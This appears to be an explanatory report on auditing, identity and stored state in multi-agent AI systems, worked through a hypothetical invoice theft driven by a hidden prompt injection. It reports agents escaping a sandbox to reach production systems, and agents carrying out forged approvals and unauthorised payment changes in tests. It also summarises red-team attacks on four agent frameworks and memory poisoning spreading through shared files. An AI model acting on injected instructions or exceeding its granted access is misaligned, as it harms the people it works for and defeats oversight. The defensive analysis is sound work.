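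OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, records traces unless a developer turns them off. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, these cover model outputs, tool calls, handoffs between agents, and guardrails, which are checks on inputs and outputs. A code change by OpenAI (2025) shows that the traces also include sensitive data by default. A company that builds its three invoice agents with this library and keeps the default settings would probably capture the hidden instruction in its traces.

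The same company might use other software to monitor the same agents. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* (2026), an add-on that sends traces in OpenTelemetry's format, also records prompts and replies by default, contrary to OpenTelemetry's advice. Sentry, an error-monitoring service, left them out by default before version 3.0 of its software. An investigator therefore can't tell from the name of the framework whether prompts and replies were recorded.

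| Tool | Text recorded by default? | What a developer can change | Where the record goes | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | No | Opt in to messages, tool arguments and results | Any compatible store | In development, August 2026 |
| Copilot in the VS Code editor | No | Turn on export, then turn on text separately | An address the user sets, by default on the same computer | 2026 guide |
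| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Exclude sensitive data, or turn off tracing | OpenAI's Traces dashboard | Default set in code from August 2025 |
| Traceloop's add-on for that SDK | Yes | Exclude the text | Any compatible store | 0.60.0, April 2026 |
| Sentry's monitoring for that SDK | No | Opt in to the text | Sentry | Before 3.0 |

LangGraph, CrewAI, Microsoft's Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit and AWS's AgentCore may have different defaults from OpenAI's library. Coding agents already differ in the kinds of record they export. OpenTelemetry lists traces, metrics and events for VS Code Copilot, but only log events and metrics for OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's Claude Code exports metrics and log events, with traces in beta. A company that uses all three would have to combine different kinds of record to follow a task from one agent to another.

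OpenTelemetry's conventions cover what a record contains. The store that receives the record determines how long it lasts and who can alter it. A company that sends traces to its own database decides both, and its database administrators can probably edit or delete the traces. A company that uses OpenAI's dashboard or Sentry depends partly on the vendor's terms.

People who control an application's settings can also stop traces from being recorded. OpenAI lets developers disable tracing for a single run or the whole program. This is useful in development, but a company that relies on traces as evidence has to protect those settings as carefully as the traces. It should also check for actions that have no trace, for instance by comparing the bank's list of payments with the paying agent's traced runs.

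### The invoice theft with a trace and with an audit record

Suppose the company followed OpenTelemetry's defaults and kept every trace. Three weeks after the theft, the investigator finds the tree of seven spans. She can see that the reading agent called the supplier-file tool a few seconds before the paying agent called the payment tool, which is a useful lead, especially if the reading agent rarely updates suppliers. But she can't see the account number or the hidden instruction, so she can't tell this run from a legitimate one in which a supplier changed banks. If the company deletes traces after two weeks, she won't have even these spans.

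Now suppose that ordinary code between the agents and the supplier file also writes an audit record of each change. The agents have no access to this code or to its log. For the false account, the entry holds:

- the time, and the ID of the reading agent, which the code has verified
- the permission the agent used, and who granted it
- the supplier, the old account number and the new one
- a fingerprint of every document the agent had read in that run
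- a fingerprint of the previous entry in the log.

A fingerprint is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. Each log entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Anyone who controls the whole log could still recompute the chain, so the company should regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere else. Similar code between the agents and the bank records each payment and the version of the supplier file that the paying agent used.

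| Question | Trace with default settings | Audit record |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The order and timing of the steps | The old and new account numbers, and the amount paid |
| Which agent did it, and on whose authority? | The name the application gave the agent | A verified agent, the permission it used and who granted it |
| What stored information influenced it? | The agents called the file tool, but the values are missing | The payment leads to a version of the file, and that version to the documents behind the change |
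| Were other agents affected? | Other runs that called the same tool | Every logged change or payment involving the thief's account |

The audit record's entry for the second payment also identifies the version of the supplier file, so an investigator can trace the payment back to its cause, the original invoice.

The record lists the documents the reading agent had read, but the investigator can't tell from it which one prompted the agent to change the account. She has to open the invoice and find the hidden text herself, which she can do only if the company kept the file. A full-text trace would have let her find it sooner, because it would show the instruction next to the tool call that followed it.

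### How many agent projects have an audit trail?

Wei studied "agent harnesses", meaning the software around a language model that runs its tools, stores its context and enforces its limits. The study covered 70 publicly available projects from a list fixed on 23 March 2026, and 67 of them were open-source repositories. For the other three, Wei used public technical material, including a leaked copy of Claude Code's source.

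AI agents helped search each codebase under a fixed protocol, and human researchers checked the evidence and made the final coding decisions. They then reviewed 15 of the projects again and initially agreed on 94% of the fields. The results for audit capability were:

| Audit capability | Share of projects | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | No explicit trail of security events |
| Basic logging | 35% | Text or operational logs |
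| Structured audit | 20% | Records of actions, actors and times |
| Tamper-evident | 5% | Records designed to reveal alteration |

The shares must be rounded, since 35% and 5% of 70 are not whole numbers. Only the last two categories come close to what the invoice investigator needs, and together they make up a quarter of the projects.

Wei does not report audit capability separately for multi-agent projects, but the totals give minimum counts. Of the 70 projects, 21 were limited to a single agent and about 28 had no audit trail, so at least seven let one agent start or work with others without an audit trail. About 17 or 18 projects had a structured or tamper-evident audit trail, so at least 31 of the 49 projects that support several agents had neither kind.

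These figures describe open-source projects better than what companies use. Only six of the 70 are official products of major AI companies, and at least 16 are variants of or related to one popular assistant, OpenClaw. LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's ADK and AWS AgentCore are not among the 70. A hobby project of a few hundred lines counts as much as a widely used coding agent. Companies can also add outside monitoring to a project that has no audit trail, or fail to turn on an audit trail that exists.

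The exact numbers may also be wrong. The researchers read only part of the code in large projects, so they could have missed an audit feature. The coded dataset is not public. Wei also reports that 89% of projects combine container isolation (running an agent's tools in a sealed-off environment) with structured security policies, but the study's own totals show that only 31% have container isolation at all. This error doesn't directly affect the audit table, but the table draws on the same records. The broad finding that strong audit trails are uncommon in these projects would still hold if the coding contained fairly large errors.

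### What the AI Agent Index found about monitoring

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers finished products instead of code. From 95 candidates, the researchers chose 30 prominent agents: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. They excluded development frameworks because a product had to work with little configuration. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public information up to 31 December 2025 and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents.

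Ten of the 30 products gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions along with its visible reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many of the business products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. Twelve products had no usage monitoring or only warned users who reached a limit. Usage monitoring was recorded separately, so these 12 may overlap with the other groups.

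Monitoring in this sense mostly means what a user can see. The Index's entry for Claude Code describes a summary of the model's reasoning and a to-do list on the screen, but not the log exports that OpenTelemetry's guide describes. The Index doesn't record how long logs are kept or whether anyone can alter them, so even the ten products with detailed traces may lack an audit log, and some of the others may have one.

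In the Index, "None" means the researchers confirmed that a feature is absent, and "None found" means they found no public information. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The share was much higher in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and impact, at 135 of 240 entries.

If a product's public documentation doesn't mention a feature, that is only weak evidence that the product lacks it. For example, if 70 of 100 products kept an audit log and half of those 70 described it publicly, a researcher would find no description for 65 products, even though 35 of them had a log. This problem is especially likely with business software, because vendors often share detailed documentation only with customers. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that the researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive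 comments.

A company that sees only "none found" on whether a product logs its agents' actions can't plan an investigation around those logs, and should ask the vendor before signing a contract. Logging is harder to establish when several vendors are involved. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed. Each may therefore hold only part of the evidence from such an agent.

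### Gaps in vendors' audit logs

An audit log can also omit events that customers expect it to contain. In August 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents, could summarise a file without recording the access in the audit log. Korman had reported the flaw to Microsoft in July. Microsoft fixed it in mid-August but told him it did not plan to notify customers or list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

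The fix applied to later activity and presumably could not recreate entries Copilot had never written. A company investigating a leak from before the fix might therefore wrongly conclude from its log that nobody had used Copilot to read a file. This is worse than having no log, because an investigator who knows a log is missing will look for other evidence.

Other gaps are deliberate and documented. In early 2026, Anthropic warned business customers on its help pages that activity in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the interface that companies use for compliance checks. Cowork was then a preview, so the exclusion may no longer apply, and customers would need to confirm this before using it for regulated work. Even when a vendor's contract includes audit logs, they may not cover every product, so a company has to check each one separately.

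Strict privacy terms can also leave a gap in logging. OpenAI does not offer its built-in tracing to organisations whose agreement with the company bars it from keeping their data, so they have to send traces to their own store. These organisations are likely to handle sensitive information and may have the greatest need for records.

### What fuller logging costs

Recording all text takes more space than the length of a conversation suggests. A model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step, and OpenTelemetry defines the input field as the chat history given to the model. Suppose an agent makes 50 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The conversation contains 100,000 tokens by the end. But the input fields of the 50 spans together hold

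2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens,

about 25 times as many. In a multi-agent system the total grows further when agents copy one another's messages into their own prompts.

Most of this is repetition, so a company can save space without losing evidence by storing each message once and referring to it from the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends keeping text in external storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, although its conventions do not yet define a common way to write the references. Storing text separately also lets the company keep the text of runs whose spans it discards in sampling. OpenTelemetry also permits cutting off long messages to save space, but this is riskier because the removed part could contain a hidden instruction.

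Exposing private data is harder to avoid. The text of the invoice agents' runs would include suppliers' bank details and perhaps employees' names and emails. If everyone who debugs the agents can read the traces, they can see data that the payment system may keep from them. A thief who got into the trace store could also use that data. External storage helps because the company can let developers see the steps and timings while only investigators can open the text.

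This compromise is difficult when a single setting turns all text on or off. VS Code Copilot has one setting that covers prompts, system instructions, tool arguments and results. Newer versions of Sentry let developers record inputs and outputs separately, but neither product's settings let a company keep the arguments of every payment while leaving out ordinary conversation. A company can do that in its own code, as in the audit record above. A payment entry needs only a few hundred characters, so the company could keep every one for years and delete the full text of most runs after a few weeks.

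The invoice theft came to light after three weeks, so a company with a similar payment cycle should keep the text for at least a month or two. The EU's six-month rule for high-risk systems does not require logs to contain every prompt. The company also has to decide whether agents can keep making payments and taking other hard-to-reverse actions when the audit log is unavailable. If they continue, some actions will have no record. Stopping them is probably better when a person can approve urgent payments by hand, even though a fault in the log could then delay every supplier's payment.

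## How do agents prove who they are?

Many agents can't prove who they are. Agent frameworks mostly tell agents apart by labels that the application assigns, and the two main standards for connecting agents don't require each agent to have its own credential. Companies can give every agent a strong identity with existing technology, and at least one platform does so whenever an agent starts. A strong identity shows which agent acted, but not whether somebody had misled it.

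### Five forms of identity

An agent can identify itself to other software in at least five ways. The table ranks them from least to most useful to an investigator trying to attribute an action.

| Form of identity | How it works | What an investigator can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Name in a prompt | A message states who sent it | Somebody wrote that name |
| Shared API key | Several agents send the same secret | Someone with the key made the request |
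| Borrowed user login | The agent uses an employee's access | The request used the employee's access, but either the employee or the agent could have made it |
| Service account | The agent logs in to an account made for software | The account made the request, which identifies the agent only if nothing else uses the account |
| Cryptographic identity per agent | The agent proves that it holds a private key of its own | Software with that agent's key made the request |

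The ranking assumes that the company handles each form with normal care. A service account that only one agent can use is better evidence than a certificate whose private key three agents can read.

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the identifiers in agent frameworks do not necessarily establish an authenticated identity. LangChain leaves roles to the application, LangGraph names workflow steps and numbers conversation threads, and AutoGen and OpenClaw assign IDs to agents.

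Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe the strongest form of identity proof in *Agyn*, a paper on their own company's open-source platform of the same name. The platform starts a separate copy of an agent for each user and task and issues it an X.509 certificate, the kind of file that websites use to prove their identity. The copy proves its identity as it connects, before any application code runs, and the platform passes that identity to every later service. Passwords and keys for tools go only to the containers that need them, so they never reach the model.

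Agyn stops a copy of an agent after five idle minutes by default and deletes that copy's network identity. The next message starts a new copy with the same files and history. One agent can therefore appear under several certificates in a single conversation, so an investigator needs a lasting record of which certificate belonged to which agent, user and task. NHIMG, a trade site on software identities, similarly says that issuing credentials per task improves security, but that reviewers can follow those credentials only if the logs keep details such as who issued each one and when it expired.

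Agents that have certificates still need to sign their messages. AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, a wiki page, describes an add-on called Oktsec that gives each agent a key pair and signs the sender, recipient, content and time of each message together.

### A payment with its delegation on record

Suppose Maria in accounting asks a planning agent to pay this week's invoices, and that agent passes the payments to a second agent that makes them. An investigator will want a record of Maria and both agents. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a user's accounts, can provide that record.

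In OAuth, an authorisation server checks who the user is and issues an access token, a credential that the software presents with each request. Many tokens are signed lists of fields, which the receiving service can read and verify. The company could record the delegation like this:

1. Maria logs in. The server issues a token that names her as the user and the planning agent as the one acting for her.
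2. The planning agent works out that €4,800 is due to a supplier and sends the task, with this token, to the paying agent.
3. The paying agent takes the token and its own credential to the authorisation server and asks for a new token for the payment service.
4. The server checks that the paying agent may act for Maria at the planning agent's request, and issues the new token.

The new token might contain these fields:

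| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's authorisation server | Shows who issued the token |
| `sub` | Maria | Names the user whose authority the agents are using |
| `act` | The paying agent, with the planning agent nested inside | Names the agent now acting and the one that delegated to it |
| `aud` | The payment service | Tells other services to refuse the token |
| `exp` | Ten minutes from now | Limits how long a stolen token works |
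| `cnf` | A fingerprint of the paying agent's public key | Makes the token useless to a thief without the matching private key |

AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity software for agents. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) shows an example token with a user and two agents nested in this way. The token also contains the task's ID and the one action the user approved, restarting a particular service. A payment version could name the supplier, the amount and the account. AGNTCY presents the token as an illustration and does not yet issue tokens like it.

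If the payment service logs these fields, the investigator can establish that the paying agent made the payment, that the planning agent requested it and that Maria had authorised the run. But the token doesn't mention the reading agent, because that agent delegated nothing. It only changed a supplier file that the other two later used. Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, but the thief's account number reached the payment as data, so the investigator also needs a record of where the file's contents came from.

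### Where the record gets lost

Skipping steps 3 and 4 is the simplest way to lose the record. If the paying agent forwards the token it received, the token identifies Maria and the planning agent to the payment service, but not the agent that made the payment. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns that forwarded tokens can make a request appear in a service's logs under the wrong identity.

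The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, therefore forbids token forwarding. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), when an MCP server, the program that offers the tools, calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server. This stops anyone from using a token where it doesn't belong. But the rule doesn't require the new token to name Maria or either agent, so the bank might record only that the company's payment server called.

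The company can repair the break by having the MCP server log the incoming token's ID next to the outgoing request. Otherwise the investigator has to match the two by time and amount, which is unreliable when agents make many similar payments. Developers have also found the rule hard to follow. peteski22 (2025) complained in *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* that the June 2025 version banned forwarding tokens without a standard way to authenticate to the next service, and that even official implementations couldn't follow the stated best practices.

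Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for communication between agents. According to its documentation, A2A messages contain no user or client identity, because the web connection carries that information. A company that stores every message but not the details of each connection would have the whole conversation without proof of who took part.

AGNTCY notes that delegation between companies using ordinary OAuth requires somebody to register each agent with each partner's authorisation server and manage the resulting secret. For 20 agents and 15 partners, that makes 300 registrations. A busy team might instead register one client for all 20 agents, but then the partners couldn't tell the agents apart. A proposed internet standard, Client ID Metadata Documents, avoids registration by letting a client use a web address as its ID and publish its public keys there.

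### What MCP and A2A require

New versions of MCP and A2A came out in 2026. Both protocols standardise how software requests permission, and they do so in much more detail than they standardise what the permission means.

| | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Optional, but a server that uses the protocol's authorisation must check that each token was issued for it | Required for every request, by a method each agent's operator chooses |
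| Agent descriptions | A client may publish details about itself at a web address it controls | An agent publishes a description and may sign it; clients should verify any signature |
| Permissions | A server can ask for additional permissions during a run | An agent must check every operation, but its operator writes the rules |
| Delegation | A server must not forward a client's token | A request for approval can pass up a chain of agents, but the standard does not define what an approval covers |

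Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes its authorization scheme optional. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate through standard input and output shouldn't use the scheme, and should instead take credentials from the computer's environment. Those credentials may well be the user's own. For servers reached over the web, the client must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for others, so a token stolen from a calendar server can't be used at a payment server.

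The scheme defines roles for clients, servers and authorisation servers, but not for agents. Three agents inside one application could share a client ID and still comply. Permissions can also build up during a run. When a server refuses a request because the token doesn't cover it, the client should ask for a new token that combines the permissions it requested earlier with those it now needs. An agent that makes one payment in the morning could still have permission to pay in the afternoon. This fits poorly with the Five Eyes advice to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them.

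The July 2026 version of MCP made six changes to authorisation. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, concludes that they clarify how to apply established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. For example, clients must now check which authorisation server sent a response whenever the response names one. These changes make it harder for clients to confuse one server with another, but they don't give agents separate identities.

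In A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file listing its skills, its address and how to authenticate to it. An attacker could copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker. Signing the cards can prevent this, but only if clients check the signatures. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide to the new version, reports that signing is optional. In the AG2 framework, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

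A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the client still has to decide whether to trust that owner. A2A has no standard registry to help with this, so a company that wants the trusted registry that the Five Eyes agencies recommend has to build or buy one.

A2A 1.0 also lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation. The paying agent could stop before a large payment, the planning agent could then pause its own task, and the request would reach Maria. Ghumare recommends sending any resulting credential through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read one sent in a message. A2A leaves the scope, duration and revocation of Maria's approval to the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension. An agent may not assume that her approval also covers later messages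 in the same task.

Maria can judge a request only by the information it shows her. "Pay €4,800 to our regular supplier" would look fine to her because the supplier and amount are both correct. To spot the problem, she would need the request to show that the account number had changed last week and that nobody had confirmed the change.

AGNTCY also points out that an A2A message has no field for the requested action, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. Automatic checks by ordinary code between two agents therefore can't reliably distinguish a request to check a supplier's balance from a request to pay the supplier. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the action, and the declaration can only narrow what the caller may do. If the planning agent declares a balance check, the paying agent should refuse to pay. If it declares a payment, the paying agent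 still has to check whether the planning agent may request one. Without this restriction, a misled agent could gain a permission just by claiming it. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

### Identity services

Cloud providers offer identity services for agents, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, Amazon's AgentCore Identity and Google Cloud's agent identities. Companies can also use SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each running program a name and a short-lived certificate. A draft internet standard by Kasselman and Lombardo similarly treats agents as workloads (running programs), and it uses OAuth for delegation. A company that already identifies its other programs this way may need little new technology for its agents.

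Subscribing to such a service doesn't necessarily give every agent its own identity. A company needs to check whether the service creates identities automatically, whether copies of an agent share one, and whether the tools an agent calls will record its identity. Benkovich and Valkov, who sell a competing platform, report that customers have to combine several Amazon services to secure AgentCore.

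AGNTCY's own identity service can build on a directory that a company already uses. When a company connects Microsoft's Entra ID, its directory of users and applications, AGNTCY registers each agent service there as a separate application with its own credentials. It also issues the agent a badge, which is a signed credential containing a description of the agent. Another company can use the badge to verify who published the agent, even if the two companies have had no earlier contact.

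Administrators can then write rules about which tools each agent may use and which uses need a person's approval. The service applies the rules at each call, so a change can take effect on the next one. That would help in the Five Eyes scenario where a system checked permissions only at start-up. But the rules are the same for every task, so an agent allowed to pay suppliers keeps that permission even when Maria has asked only for a report.

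### How agents identify themselves to websites

Website operators have even less information for identifying a visiting agent, since they usually have no relationship with the company behind it. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 prominent agent products in their index published stable user-agent strings and internet address ranges. A user-agent string is a label that software sends with each web request. Any program can copy it, but a site can check whether the request came from one of the published addresses.

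Six products used labels resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A site can verify the signature with OpenAI's published public key, and can check it again during an investigation if it stored the signed request. The signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but an investigator would probably need OpenAI's help to find out which customer was using it.

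These figures are based on public information at the end of 2025, and some of the products have probably changed since. A site can easily block an agent that identifies itself, so developers had a reason not to identify theirs. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because the company's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that its assistants work like human assistants when they fetch content for a user.

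In the index, 20 of the 30 products supported MCP, but only six supported A2A, all of them platforms for businesses. Few prominent products could therefore have read an agent's signed A2A card.

### Testing a forged approval in four frameworks

Lazer and colleagues tested how LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw handle identity and permissions under attack. They ran 12 experiments across seven trust boundaries, which are points where data or requests pass between parties that should not automatically trust each other. Three of these boundaries separated the model from users, outside content and tools. The other four separated agents from files, the execution environment, memory and other agents. All four frameworks used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. An attack counted as successful only if it had its intended effect, such as opening a protected file.

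| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Instructions to open a secret file, from a user or in a document (two experiments) | All four resisted three of the four wordings; with the fourth, all except AutoGen used the forbidden tool, but none revealed the secret |
| Combining available tools to reach a secret | Succeeded in all four |
| Changing what a file reference points to after the permission check | Succeeded in all four |
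| Requesting a file outside the permitted folder | Failed in all four |
| Instructions to run harmful system commands | Failed in all four; in LangChain, only a required approval prevented it |
| Passing disguised instructions from a restricted component to a privileged one | Succeeded in three and partly in LangChain |
| Passing a harmful command from a planner to an executor | A safeguard at the last step blocked it in all four |
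| False claims in the conversation | Agents repeated them in 67% to 93% of responses |
| False records in long-term memory | Agents repeated them in 45% to 49% of responses |
| A delegated request without authority | Succeeded in all four without a check, failed in all four with one |
| A forged approval from a trusted reviewer | Succeeded in all four without a check, failed in all four with one |

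The last two experiments are the most relevant to identity. In one, a project summary contained a claim of administrative authority and a request for a protected file. An upstream agent turned this text into a formal request, and a downstream agent with access opened the file and disclosed the secret in it. In the other, an outsider claimed in a message that a reviewer had approved an action, and the agents carried it out.

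The researchers then added a check that the sender of a delegated request had the right to delegate the action. If not, the system removed the action from the request. For approvals, they required a structured record from a dedicated reviewer that matched the action, file name and request ID. Both checks worked in every framework. A company may therefore be able to prevent this kind of impersonation inside its own system without certificates, as long as attackers can't write to the approval records.

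The identical results also show that these two experiments reveal little about the frameworks themselves. Lazer and colleagues built one version without the check and another with it, and they say the outcomes describe those configurations, not guarantees by the frameworks. They also didn't comprehensively test credential-based authentication or companies' identity systems, so the study can't show how much cryptographic identity would add.

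The choice of model is another limitation, since GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and newer ones may be harder to mislead. This matters less for the changed file reference, where the fault lies in when the software checks permission. The long-term memory result is also difficult to interpret because the setup was unreliable even without an attack, with agents giving the expected answer to only 24% to 33% of the questions.

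These experiments don't establish that delegation made the agents more vulnerable. The agents disclosed the secret in the delegation experiment and not in the ones with a single document-reading task, but the instructions and tasks also differed, so this isn't the controlled comparison that Yang and colleagues call for.

### The right tool with the wrong account number

A system can verify an agent's identity without checking whether the agent's request is allowed. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for this problem in the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another agent framework) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use Stripe's payment services. The audit examined whether, by default, the software checks the specific values in each tool call against a policy before carrying it out.

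All three systems in the audit limit which tools an agent can use. They may also check the form of a value, for instance that an account number is text, but they don't check whether the agent may pay that account. LangChain requires human approval only if developers set it up. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with restricted keys, but within those limits it passes on the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies. Stripe's own servers may apply further checks, which the audit did not cover.

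To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool that could change which account received a merchant's payouts in a simulated payment system. LangChain then executed a fixed tool call, standing in for a misled model's output, that changed the account to an attacker's. The test did not measure how often a model would make such a call.

A companion test of 27 models measured how often they attempted an unauthorised action when an attacker presented it as part of their task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average and the 15 flagship models 19%, though some models in both groups had high rates. GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the four-framework test, attempted it every time. The difference could matter in practice because companies often choose cheaper models for routine work such as reading invoices.

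Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which checks each call before it runs. A call goes through only if it passes every applicable check:

- The policy lists the tool.
- Restricted values, such as account numbers, are on an approved list.
- Any amount of money is a valid number within a limit.
- An action that must not happen twice has a unique key to prevent repetition.

ScopeGate blocked the payout change because the attacker's account wasn't on the approved list. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see why its earlier attempts had failed. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but a system that wrongly blocked 26% of legitimate calls would still have about a 5% chance of allowing all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company would want a much larger trial before using it to control supplier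 payments.

The agents must also be unable to change the approved list. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. In the invoice case, the supplier file would be unsafe as the list of approved accounts because the reading agent can edit it. ScopeGate would find the thief's account there and approve the payment. The company would need a separate list that only people can change, and someone would have to confirm each supplier's new bank details.

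### When the right agent has been misled

The main objection to agent identity is that it would not have stopped the invoice theft, because the paying agent was genuine and had permission to pay suppliers.

The usual argument for agent identity is that it limits the damage a misled agent can do. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) propose in *Authenticated Workflows* that software verify a signature and apply a policy whenever an agent handles a prompt, tool, piece of data or stored context. They argue that the agent can then do only what the policy permits, even if an attacker corrupts its reasoning.

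Separate accounts help more when each agent's permissions are narrow. If the three invoice agents share one account, an attacker who misleads any of them can use the permissions of all three. With separate accounts, the attacker gets one agent's permissions, plus anything that agent can get the others to do. The company could then let the reading agent propose a change to a supplier's bank details but not make it, and this theft would fail. It can't reliably enforce that limit while all three agents use the same key.

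Rajagopalan and Rao claim more than this when they write that attackers would have to break cryptography instead of writing clever prompts. Their system caught every violation in 174 test cases without a false alarm, but the customer has to write the policy. If the policy lets the paying agent pay any account in the supplier file, the theft goes through with valid signatures. A missing policy adds no restrictions in their design, whereas ScopeGate refuses anything that its policy doesn't list. ScopeGate's approach is safer for payments, though it will interrupt more legitimate work while the company is still writing its rules. (Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, a security company.)

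AGNTCY argues that permissions should belong to a task and end with it. It cites a test in which OpenAI's agents, trying to solve a security benchmark, escaped their restricted environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This example only partly supports the argument, because the agents exploited an unknown software flaw to gain access that nobody had granted them, and narrower permissions might not have stopped that. Task-based permissions would help more in an ordinary case such as Maria's report, where the payment agent should have no permission to pay.

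Separate credentials also help after damage has been done. The company can block the reading agent while the other two keep working, and it can list every supplier record that agent has changed. If the three agents shared a key, the company would have to block them all and review everything any of them did.

Knowing who took each step doesn't reveal which step caused the loss. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems on which the best of three early methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. They recommend that each record name the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible and the approval in force, and include a count of how often agents have used that approval. If Maria approved one payment and the paying agent made two, the count would reveal the extra payment, even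 though both came from the right agent with a valid credential.

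## What do agents store between sessions, and can it be undone?

Developers can usually return an agent to an earlier saved state, but this undoes only part of what the agent has done. It doesn't reverse a payment, and it rarely affects copies that other agents hold. Corrupted memory is especially hard to clean up. In simulations, it has spread between assistants whose only connection was the files their users shared.

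### Five kinds of stored state

| Kind | Who writes it | Who reads it later | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint: a saved copy of a run's state | The software around the agent, at set points | The same run when it resumes, or a new branch of it | Until it reaches the deployer's limit, if there is one |
| Session history: the messages and tool results of one conversation | The software, as the conversation goes on | The same agent, at its next turn | Until it expires or someone deletes it |
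| Long-term memory: facts and preferences from earlier sessions | The agent, or memory software that extracts them | Later sessions, sometimes of other agents | Until something overwrites or deletes it |
| Shared document | Any person or agent with write access | Anyone who opens it, perhaps at another company | As long as any copy exists |
| Summary of a history that has grown too long | Usually a model | The same agent, for the rest of the session | Until the next summary replaces it |

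Ordinary software writes the checkpoints, but they include text the agent has read, so the hidden instruction in the invoice could end up in all five kinds of state even if the thief can't access any of them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which some agents passed harmful goals on through shared files after researchers disabled the agents' memory interface. Turning off long-term memory doesn't isolate agents that can still write files.

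### What the agent kits save

LangGraph keeps short-term and long-term state separate. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves a snapshot at each step of a run and groups the snapshots into threads, such as one per conversation. Facts that should outlast a thread go into a separate store. Returning a thread to an earlier snapshot doesn't change that store, so if the reading agent had saved the thief's account number there, the number would still be there after the rollback.

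OpenAI's Agents SDK saves session histories. It encrypts them and makes them expire only if the developer uses a separate wrapper.

| Feature | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Saving state | Automatic on LangChain's Agent Server; otherwise the developer adds it | The developer adds a session |
| Separation | By thread, with a store that spans threads | By session ID |
| Encryption | Optional | Optional |
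| Expiry | No default limit on checkpoints; the deployer can set one | Optional |
| Source of each stored fact | The developer has to record it | The developer has to record it |
| Going back | Resume or branch from an earlier checkpoint | Branch from an earlier turn, with one type of session |

Thread and session IDs keep conversations apart but don't control access, so the application still has to check that whoever requests a conversation may read it. AWS offers a database store for LangGraph's checkpoints, with optional expiry and compression. AgentCore's memory service is a separate product, and a company has to check its settings too.

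Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems and grouped them by what a rollback restores:

| What a rollback restores | Examples | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the progress of the work | LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's ADK, Microsoft's Agent Framework | Project files and running programs |
| Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Hermes, Cline | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere |
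| A whole virtual computer, including its memory | E2B | Everything outside that computer |

A snapshot that covers more of an agent's state restores it more consistently. Cline lets a user restore the files and the task history separately, which can leave an agent with old files and a newer history in which it has already checked them. E2B avoids this problem by saving files and memory together. None of these systems can reverse changes the agent made to outside systems, such as a bank account balance.

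Checkpoint stores also have ordinary software flaws. In late 2025, LangGraph's maintainers disclosed and patched two. One could let maliciously altered saved data run code when a program loaded it, and the other exposed the SQLite version of the store to crafted search queries. Companies should install such fixes promptly and restrict write access to checkpoints as strictly as write access to code.

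### What to record when state moves

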